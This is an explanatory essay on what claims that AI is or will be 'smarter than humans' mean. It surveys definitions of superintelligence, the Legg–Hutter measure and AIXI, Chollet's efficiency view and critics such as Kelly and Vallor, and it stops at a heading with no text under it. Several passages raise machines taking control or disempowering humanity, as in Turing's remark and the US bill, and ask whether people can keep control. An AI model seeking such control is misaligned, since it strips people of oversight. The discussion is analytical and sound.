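# Whether AI could surpass humans intellectually, and what "smarter than humans" measures

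## What it means to say that a machine is smarter than people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as proving theorems, writing programs or planning a journey. Since the field's early years, some of its leading figures have expected machines to surpass people intellectually. Most writers now use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system with roughly the mental range of an ordinary person, and "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses people in intellect.

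Experts disagree about how near superintelligence is. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, a report from September 2026, the MIT professor Max Tegmark said that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the same reporters that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Their disagreement is partly about facts, but some of it probably comes from the wording. The claim that "machines will be smarter than people" doesn't specify which people, what tools they may use, which tasks count, or how to combine results on different tasks into one verdict. Two people who settle these points differently can disagree about whether the same machine has surpassed humans.

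### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The usual starting point is a definition by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This test is strict because the machine must far surpass even the best person in every intellectual activity, so one that excels at mathematics but fails at conversation would not qualify. Good included the design of machines among these activities because a machine that was better at it than people could build still better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

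The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a standard that was about as high but slightly less broad. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. It could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom granted that they can do things no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

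Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and later writers tend to quote this version. It replaces "the best human brains" in his earlier wording with "humans". The book also describes a series of increasingly high levels, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes these passages. A system first matches a human baseline, then matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and becomes a "strong superintelligence" only when it far exceeds that combined capability.

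A more recent wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The call itself doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together. A machine that beats every individual chemist might still lose to a laboratory of five hundred. When CBS News asked Tegmark for an example, he used the second meaning and described AIs that together are smarter than "all 8 billion of us". He said that would "certainly count", which leaves open whether something less would count too.

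The most detailed attempt to define the threshold is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since revised. It places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of them, because current models are. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The standard for a collective is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve if it could recruit from the entire human population, whether through its single best member or through a team of ideal size. Bostrom refused to count organisations as superintelligences in 1998, but under this definition a superintelligence must outperform them. A single ASI may itself consist of millions of instances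 working in parallel.

*What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies are to use "super intelligence" as their name for AI in general, whatever its ability. In official documents that follow the order, the term therefore doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people.

### Which people, and with what tools

A definition's reference group is the set of humans it compares the machine with, and changing that group can change whether the machine counts as smarter than people. A machine that worked at the level of a competent human expert, and no higher, across a broad range of mental tasks would beat the median adult at almost all of them, since hardly anyone is expert in more than a field or two. It would not beat the best specialist in any field, so it would fail Good's test and Bostrom's 1998 test. Genewein and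 colleagues place such a system between AGI and ASI, but concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

The choice could have legal consequences. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. That would include the expert-level machine and, on a natural reading, a system that only equals the median adult. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* is narrower, because the system has to exceed human performance and do so "across most domains". Neither wording specifies which humans, so a court that compared machines with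 the median adult would ban very different systems from one that compared them with Nobel laureates.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. A person can solve more problems with a search engine and textbooks than with only a pencil, so human performance rises as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the absurd extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore require a superintelligence to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with only the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. That amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour, about what an entire specialised research field can supply in a decade. The machine should also finish sooner, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

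They offer these figures as an illustration, and they could have chosen a different year. Choosing 2026 would set a higher bar, because experts in 2026 have capable AI systems to help them. Nobody could run the contest, so any judgment would depend on estimates of what such a group might have achieved.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a test with no date in it, which counts a system as an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. A machine might outdo every research field of 2010 and still do better with human partners, so it would pass the dated test but fail this one. They kept the dated test, arguing that the other could be much harder to pass if people can keep amplifying their own abilities with AI. They also argued that the undated test tempts readers to conclude that people would be obsolete, when people would still be needed to direct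 the system's abilities toward something people find worthwhile.

### Three kinds of superiority

Even if everyone agrees on the people and the tools, there is more than one way to combine results on separate tasks into one verdict. A machine is superior across the board if it does better than the reference group on every task in a stated set. It is superior on average, a weaker standard, if it has a higher weighted mean over the set, where the weights reflect how much each task matters. It is superior in contest if it wins more often than not when the two sides compete directly.

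An example with invented scores shows how these differ. A person and two machines take three tests, each scored out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 56.25 |
| Machine B | 70 | 65 | 62 | 65.7 | 64.75 |

With equal weights, machine A beats the person comfortably. If the third task matters twice as much as each of the others, A loses with the same scores. If *w* is the weight on the third task and the other two share the remainder equally, A's mean is 92.5 − 72.5*w*, which is above the person's 60 only while *w* is below about 0.45. Someone who says that A is smarter than the person is therefore taking a position, perhaps without noticing, on how much the third task matters.

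Machine B comes out ahead of the person under any weights, because it leads by 10, 5 and 2 points, and any weighted mean of those leads lies between 2 and 10. Yet with equal weights, machine A has a higher mean than B, even though A fails badly at something the person can do.

A has an uneven profile, which people in the field often call jaggedness. Present systems are more like A, and Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

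Superiority across the board has its own weakness because it depends on the list of tasks. If the list gains a fourth task on which B scores 55 and the person 60, B is no longer superior across the board. On a long enough list, almost any machine will lose somewhere. This is presumably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all domains" and the Future of Life Institute "essentially all cognitive tasks". These qualifiers allow a few losses, but they do not specify how many, or whether losing on an important task counts for more than losing on a trivial one, so the problem of weights returns in a milder form. *From AGI to ASI* uses both kinds of standard. Its working definition of ASI is close to superiority across the board, while its formal grounding is the Legg–Hutter score, an average over all computable tasks that gives simpler ones more weight.

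The winner of a contest can depend on how the task is chosen. Suppose machine A outscores a person on two of three tasks, and the person outscores A on the third. If each task is equally likely to be drawn, A wins two-thirds of the rounds. If the third task comes up half the time, A wins only half the rounds, which doesn't make it superior. If one side can choose the task, that side can win every round. Test scores alone therefore cannot predict who will win when the two sides also compete over which tasks are used.

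### Outperforming people and ruling them

The claim that machines will "dominate" people intellectually can mean that they will outperform people at mental work. It can also mean that they will rule people, who would then lose control, which here means the lasting ability to decide what AI systems do and to correct or stop them. A chess program dominates its human opponents in the first sense but has no power over anyone.

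Writers have moved between the two senses from early on. Turing thought in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and he continued, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser 2012). The first forecast is about ability and the second about power. Much of the later debate concerns whether the second follows from the first.

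Good opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out that condition.

The American bill treats the two senses as alternatives. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the ban covers a system if it exceeds human cognitive ability, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Listing the conditions separately is sensible, because a machine like A, superb at breaking into computer networks and poor at most other things, might meet the second without the first. A machine could also outperform everyone at everything and still do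 what people tell it, if they have found a way to make it safe.

Four views have formed around these ambiguities. One is that a single measure can rank any two minds, human or artificial, and another is that intelligence has no single scale. The other two concern power. Some people expect machines more capable than humans to take control, while others deny that superior intellect would bring control. These groups disagree on five questions. Is there one general ability, in people or in machines? What have comparisons between people and machines shown so far? Will machines surpass people in all areas? How much does an intellectual advantage help? Can the less capable keep control of the more capable?

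## The view that any two minds can be ranked by one measure

Most people would agree that a dog is smarter than a fly and that a person is smarter than a dog. If these comparisons make sense, they must depend on some quality that very different creatures have in different amounts. That quality can't be vocabulary or skill at arithmetic, since dogs and flies have next to none of either. A machine might have some of it too, which would put the machine on the same scale.

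Existing tests do not provide that scale. An IQ score shows only how someone compares with other people. Test designers also assume that the test taker isn't a collection of programs written to answer IQ questions, which is safe with people but not with computers. The Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's, measures likeness to people, so a machine does better by faking typing errors and hiding how fast it can multiply. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure that isn't tied to humans. The measure assigns a single number to any agent, and it is probably the most fully worked-out version of the view that one scale can rank all minds.

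### From a definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward takes the place of instructions. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog but can give it treats until it works out what earns them, and the same method works on anything that can react to a signal.

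One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar for each right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

The formula adds up how well an agent does in every environment of this kind:

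Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick each action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up over all environments that a computer program can simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the Legg–Hutter score.

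Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. This cap keeps the score finite. It also means the formula needs no separate setting for how much later rewards count, because each environment has its own timetable of rewards. Without the cap, the ranking of two agents could depend on that setting. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another experiments for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900.

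The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. Some environments have to count more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favoured the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. Yet the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers as *k* goes from 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Nothing in the four numbers rules out 58, but the people who set intelligence tests mark it wrong, and Legg and Hutter think that preferring 10 is part of being intelligent. Under their weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

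The score gives sensible results in clear cases. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also scores low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter conclude that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions worked after each observation would outscore Deep Blue.

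### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It starts by giving every computable environment a probability of 2^(−K), so simpler ones are more likely. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted what it saw. Before each action, it considers every possible future, weighs each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No other agent can score higher, because AIXI's starting probabilities are the same as the weights in the score.

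No computer can run AIXI. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) explains why with an imagined program that searches for K, the length of the shortest program with a given output. Suppose the search has found one program that produces the output, while a shorter one is still running. The shorter one might eventually stop with the same output, or it might run forever, and no general method can tell which (this is the halting problem). The search can therefore keep improving its estimate of K, but it has no way to confirm that it has reached the true value. Legg and Hutter concede that even if someone could compute K, running through all the futures would be hopeless in practice.

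AIXI is superior only on average across environments, so its superiority depends on how much weight each environment gets. Hibbard notes that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, which starts without that knowledge, and that nobody should want to ride in a car that AIXI is driving.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The weights come from K, which depends on the programming language. Chess takes only a few bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for it, but thousands in another. Legg and Hutter therefore must choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure all program lengths on it.

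A toy case with invented numbers shows what can happen. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| | K, first machine | Weight | K, second machine | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Environment 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Environment 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

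On the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375, so B ranks as more intelligent. On the second machine, the programs for environments 2 and 3 are each one bit longer, so A scores 0.4875 and B about 0.369. This reverses the order, even though both agents behave as before.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. Two reference machines can disagree about K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. For many purposes in computer science, this fixed number of bits hardly matters because the programs are long. In the score, however, K appears in an exponent, so a translator of only 20 bits allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple, but they had no proof.

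Eight years later, Hutter helped show how bad the problem could get. Leike and Hutter (2015) describe their results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* as "entirely negative". Their main device is a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however poor, such as always pressing the left-hand button. It favours an environment that behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect while AIXI keeps pressing that button. If AIXI ever presses anything else, it receives no further reward. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so AIXI initially assigns it an overwhelmingly high probability.

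If AIXI puts 99% of its belief on the punishing environment, pressing another button has an expected value of at most 0.01, because AIXI gives only a 1% chance to environments where doing so could be rewarded. AIXI keeps pressing the left-hand button as long as its expected value is higher than that. It also never finds out that the punishment isn't real, because the punishing environment and the ordinary ones would produce exactly the same observations until it tries something else. An agent that has to act learns only about the actions it takes, whereas a weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was and can use it to correct bad initial assumptions.

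With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a normal reference machine. Even if AIXI is left unchanged, the scoring can give nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores close to 0, while the best agents score close to 1. For any computable policy, there is also a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the top score. This holds even for the policy of doing nothing, mostly because such a machine penalizes every agent that acts.

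Hibbard had found a related problem in 2009. For any environment, there is a reference machine on which an agent's overall score is almost exactly half its score in that environment, and all other environments count for almost nothing. Someone who chose a reference machine that favored chess against a fixed opponent could rank Deep Blue above agents that learn far more broadly.

Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any two agents that behave differently, one can build an environment that rewards the first forever once their actions differ and gives the second nothing. Not even a superintelligence is superior to another agent in this sense, so every ranking of all agents on one scale needs weights that somebody has to choose.

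### Free lunches and simple worlds

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, state roughly that all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three coin tosses. Someone who guesses each toss from the ones before it will get an average of 1.5 right over the eight sequences, whatever rule they use, because after any given start, heads comes next in exactly as many of the sequences as tails. Any rule that beats this average on some sequences falls short by the same total on others.

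Some critics concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that a universal measure of intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorems assume equal weights for all environments, which their score doesn't use. But if all methods tie under equal weights, then any lead one has over another depends on the choice of unequal weights, and that choice needs its own defence. Occam's razor supports some preference for simpler environments, but it doesn't settle which language to measure simplicity in, or whether the weight should halve with every extra bit of description length.

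Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, thinks that the measure gives too much weight to simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those of 100 bits or fewer. Much of what we value in human intellect, such as the ability to bring up a child or run a hospital, would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could be hopeless at all of it with almost no effect on its score.

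Alexander proposes comparing two agents by treating each environment as a voter for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the size of the lead. An election with infinitely many voters can use fair-seeming rules for combining votes that are impossible in a finite election. Under any of these rules, either one agent wins or the two tie, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But the rules depend on a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter. Mathematicians have proved both that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can write one down. Alexander accepts that different choices of voters and rules can give opposite results for the same two agents, and suggests that these choices may measure different types of intelligence. His proposal therefore does not provide a single scale for all minds.

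### Natural machines and practical tests

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" reference machine. This is a problem for the obvious reply to Leike and Hutter, which is that their machines are contrived and the score would behave well on a natural one. They agree that their machines are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines in 2010 by how easily universal machines simulate each other. He hoped the process would settle on a stable set of preferred machines, but no stable answer exists.

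Another idea is to accept only machines that need just a short translator to and from some ordinary one. This excludes fewer machines than one might hope. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine behind a dogmatic prior at the 1% level can run an ordinary machine's programs with at most 7 extra bits. The length of the translator in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the favoured policy is, and doing nothing is a very simple policy. We would also need to know already which machine is the ordinary one.

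Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took a more practical approach and tested one simple machine. They used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and generated random programs to serve as environments. Long programs are less likely to come up by chance, so random sampling builds in the preference for simple ones without the need to compute K. They discarded programs that ran too long, which avoids the halting problem. An agent's score is its average reward, and half of the environments have their rewards reversed so that acting at random scores zero.

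Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 samples each. When trials lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order they had expected, from simple learners at the bottom to MC-AIXI, a cut-down version of AIXI that a computer can run, at the top. In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learns slowly. Minor changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5, made no real difference to the results.

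This is decent evidence that the score isn't erratic in ordinary use. But they tried only one reference machine, BF, as they admit, and the agents were a handful of learning programs whose order was fairly easy to guess without a universal measure. Changing the machine is most likely to matter for agents with very different strengths, like A and B in the toy case, which are also the hard ones to rank.

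The experiment also somewhat weakens Alexander's objection. When Legg and Veness looked through their random environments, they found those with programs under 5 symbols dull, but by about 30 symbols many seemed incomprehensible to them. Thirty symbols in BF come to roughly 100 bits, so some environments on the simple side of Alexander's line would baffle a person. Still, being incomprehensible doesn't make a puzzle resemble a real setting such as a hospital. People might even do badly on such a scale. Legg and Veness mention a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011), in which human subjects did no better than a simple learning program. They suspect that the randomly structured environments suited algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had also wondered whether humans would score very high, since human brains are largely set up for human senses. If a universal measure ranked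 a 1980s-style learning program level with a person, most of us would think the measure was flawed, at least as a guide to what we mean by "smarter than humans".

One solution is to choose the weights with human concerns in mind. Legg and Veness suggest that a more elaborate reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to how often it occurs there. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, partly take this approach. They treat the theory around AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, but their working definition of superintelligence covers only human activities. The theory helps to make sense of the idea of intelligence above the human level, while the actual comparison uses tasks that people care about.

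That seems to be the most defensible form of the view. It mostly excludes environments that give no further reward after one wrong button press, because hardly anything people do is like that, and one agent can beat another at everything on a limited list. But it gives up the claim that the ranking holds for any two minds regardless of anyone's interests. Whether the list should include more mathematics or more child-rearing depends on what matters to us, which computer science can't determine.

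### Measuring how efficiently a mind learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, so its skill is weak evidence of how well it would handle something new. He proposed to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from what it has encountered before.

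The Legg–Hutter score has no such discount. It favours agents that learn quickly from their observations, since they start collecting reward sooner. But an agent that starts with the answers gets full credit, and Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they wouldn't mind if it worked from an extremely large table of stored responses. Leike and Hutter showed that a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to the top score by using a long enough table of AIXI's first moves. By Chollet's definition, that agent has enormous prior knowledge, learns nothing, and has practically no intelligence.

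Legg and Hutter had rejected definitions that include limits on resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument about hardware, but Chollet is mainly concerned with knowledge and practice, where needing less does seem to be a sign of intelligence. If a program needs ten million games to get as good at chess as a teenager gets in five thousand, many people would say that the teenager has the quicker mind, even though the two play equally well.

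Chollet's measure is also hard to apply, because it requires knowing how much each side brought to the task. A teenager has a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience with objects and opponents, while a language model has read a large part of what people have written, and there is no agreed way to put the two on one scale. Chollet's practical answer was the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of puzzles that need only basic notions nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He also argued that any such measure must be relative to a range of tasks, and for general intelligence he chose the human range. A system that learned human tasks slowly and some alien set of tasks very fast would rank below us on his test, but might well rank above us on a test that the aliens designed.

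## The view that intelligence has no single scale

If aliens would rank minds differently than we do, there may be no correct ranking. Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against a single ranking in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Intelligence is not a single dimension," he wrote, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept."

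### Kelly's five objections

Kelly argues that if there were one scale, we could rank animals as different as a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale by intelligence, and nobody has a measurement that does this. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, yet the rest of its mind is dim compared with ours. Kelly thinks people picture a ladder of minds because they wrongly picture evolution as a ladder, with humans at the top. Every living species has been evolving for equally long, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person.

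Kelly's point about evolution gives his view little support, since two species can have equally long histories and very different abilities. His list of animals is better evidence, but he picked animals that are hard to order. Most people could easily rank a clam, a cat and a human by intelligence. The list shows that some pairs of minds have no clear order, but it leaves open whether humans and a future machine would be such a pair.

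His second objection is that people don't have general-purpose minds and machines won't either. No engineer can optimize everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each job worse than a machine built for that job. This may be true, but a general system could lose to specialized machines at every job and still beat people at all of them.

Third, any universal computer can in theory imitate any other, but only with unlimited time and memory, which real computers lack. Kelly therefore expects that only something like living brain tissue, not computer chips, could think much as we do at our speed, and that making it would cost more than having a baby. Fourth, he sees no reason to think that intelligence can grow without limit, or that the limit is far above us. In 2017 he also found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, although the resources going into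 it were. Fifth, he rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of brainpower holds up progress. Curing cancer also takes experiments, which can't go faster than cells' metabolism allows.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply published the same year on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), points out that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right on all five counts. It only has to outperform us, so it need not resemble a human mind or be unlimited. Only Kelly's first objection, if it succeeds, would make comparing AI with human intelligence meaningless. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

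### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But they refuse to combine performance across goals and environments into a single score, because there are a great many of both and they see no way to sort and weight them all that isn't arbitrary.

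Chilson and Schwitzgebel first criticize the idea of "human level". It shifts, because people downgrade an achievement once a machine manages it. Mastery of chess used to look like a peak of human intellect, but it no longer seemed enough after computers achieved it. The idea is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a formula that rates a system at 3.56 for general intelligence. The formula could penalize gross incompetence so that brilliance at one task can't make up for it, but its designer would have to choose the size of the penalty. Another formula that is about as plausible would give a very different result.

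Recent disagreements suggest that the vagueness is real. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Within weeks, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) noted that the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues had answered yes. Both sides were judging much the same language models, so much of the disagreement is probably about the standard.

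The third fault is that the standard centres on humans without a good reason. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they can't spell, so they could equally be the benchmark. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Calling a language model stupid because it fails in a desert without power might be as unfair as a dolphin judging our intelligence by how well we echolocate.

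Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with abilities far above ours in some areas and below ours in others. It might produce a superhuman insight and a silly mistake within the same area. AI has a different architecture from a brain and no evolutionary history of finding food and mates, needs that even an octopus shares with us. They therefore want to drop the usual sequence in which AI goes from narrow to human-level to superintelligent.

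Some AI researchers go further and deny that human intelligence is general. In a December 2025 podcast, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, called human generality an illusion and pointed to chess, at which he said "We suck." Hassabis answered that brains are "extremely general" because in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

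LeCun and three co-authors returned to the point in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply that people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without practical limits, while LeCun is describing what it does learn within them.

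But LeCun and his co-authors want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we can do, and that can also do useful things we can't. A person can therefore reject the idea of general intelligence and still expect machines to do better than people at everything people care about.

### Savants and the word "superhuman"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, who had earlier described an uneven profile of this kind. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she calls today's chatbots "savant systems". They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they make up facts, flatter their users and sometimes behave erratically in ways that most adults don't. She still counts them as general intelligences because they combine information from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations.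 Dogs and octopuses are general intelligences in this sense too.

Schneider thinks AI could skip the human-like stage that many people expect to come shortly before superintelligence. A chatbot with all its faults fixed would still write much faster than any person, so it would match us only if its makers deliberately slowed it down, and she can't see why they would. A machine with the normal human mix of abilities might therefore never appear as a warning that superintelligence is near. Schneider uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both savant systems and superintelligence, and says savant systems already exist. She leaves open whether AI will ever outdo us in every respect, since it may remain poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

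Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". She points out that nobody talks about superhuman cheetahs, although cheetahs run faster than we do. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor accepts that brains might turn out to be computers of some kind, but denies that people are only machines for completing tasks. Bengio defines superhuman AI on his website as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and Vallor wonders whether everything a human does is a task. She says that someone who treats playing with a child as a search for the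 most efficient solution is doing it wrong.

Part of this disagreement is about words. People call a crane's strength superhuman without meaning that the crane is a better sort of person. Vallor is also confident that today's AI feels nothing, but Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness, so a machine without feelings could meet it. Her question about tasks is harder to answer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out whatever nobody pays for. A machine could beat people at everything on such a list partly because the list omits what people do best. Vallor still agrees that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous and that governments urgently need to govern them better, but she doesn't think anyone has to call them superhuman to make that case.

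### Being better at everything

These arguments make a strong case against any single ranking of all minds, but they don't show that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The reply on the Princeton blog explains why with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. The author, by his own account a poor player, is worse at each of these skills than every major-league center fielder, so he can tell that they are all better players without deciding how much throwing matters compared with hitting.

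This is superiority across the board, which requires a list of skills but no weights, as with machine B in the three-task example. A commenter on the post objected that we know what a center fielder has to do but may not understand intelligence as well.

The objection has some force, but it matters less than it seems, because we don't need to agree on one correct way to divide up the mind. Suppose one list of abilities has a single entry for writing, and another splits it into poems, contracts and jokes. A machine that beats people at all three also beats them at writing as a whole, however anyone combines the scores. The reverse doesn't hold, because a machine could be better at writing overall and still be hopeless at jokes. So a machine that beats people on every entry of a very detailed list will also beat them on any coarser list made by grouping those entries. This doesn't address Vallor's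 worry that the list leaves something out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concede even more to Kelly. A page on the book's website, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, says no, and grants that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that people are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. Machines could open up a similar gap over us, they say, and there are "levels AI hasn't reached".

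Their companion page, *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, argues that one person can be smarter than another without being better at everything. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, it may be hard to say which is smarter. But if one is better at one skill and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to call them equal. That judgment still depends on how much weight each skill gets, but only slightly. If every lead is the same size, the sibling with one lead comes out ahead only if that skill counts for more than the other two thousand combined. People who disagree about almost every weight could still agree about such a lopsided case.

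### Why some human strengths might last

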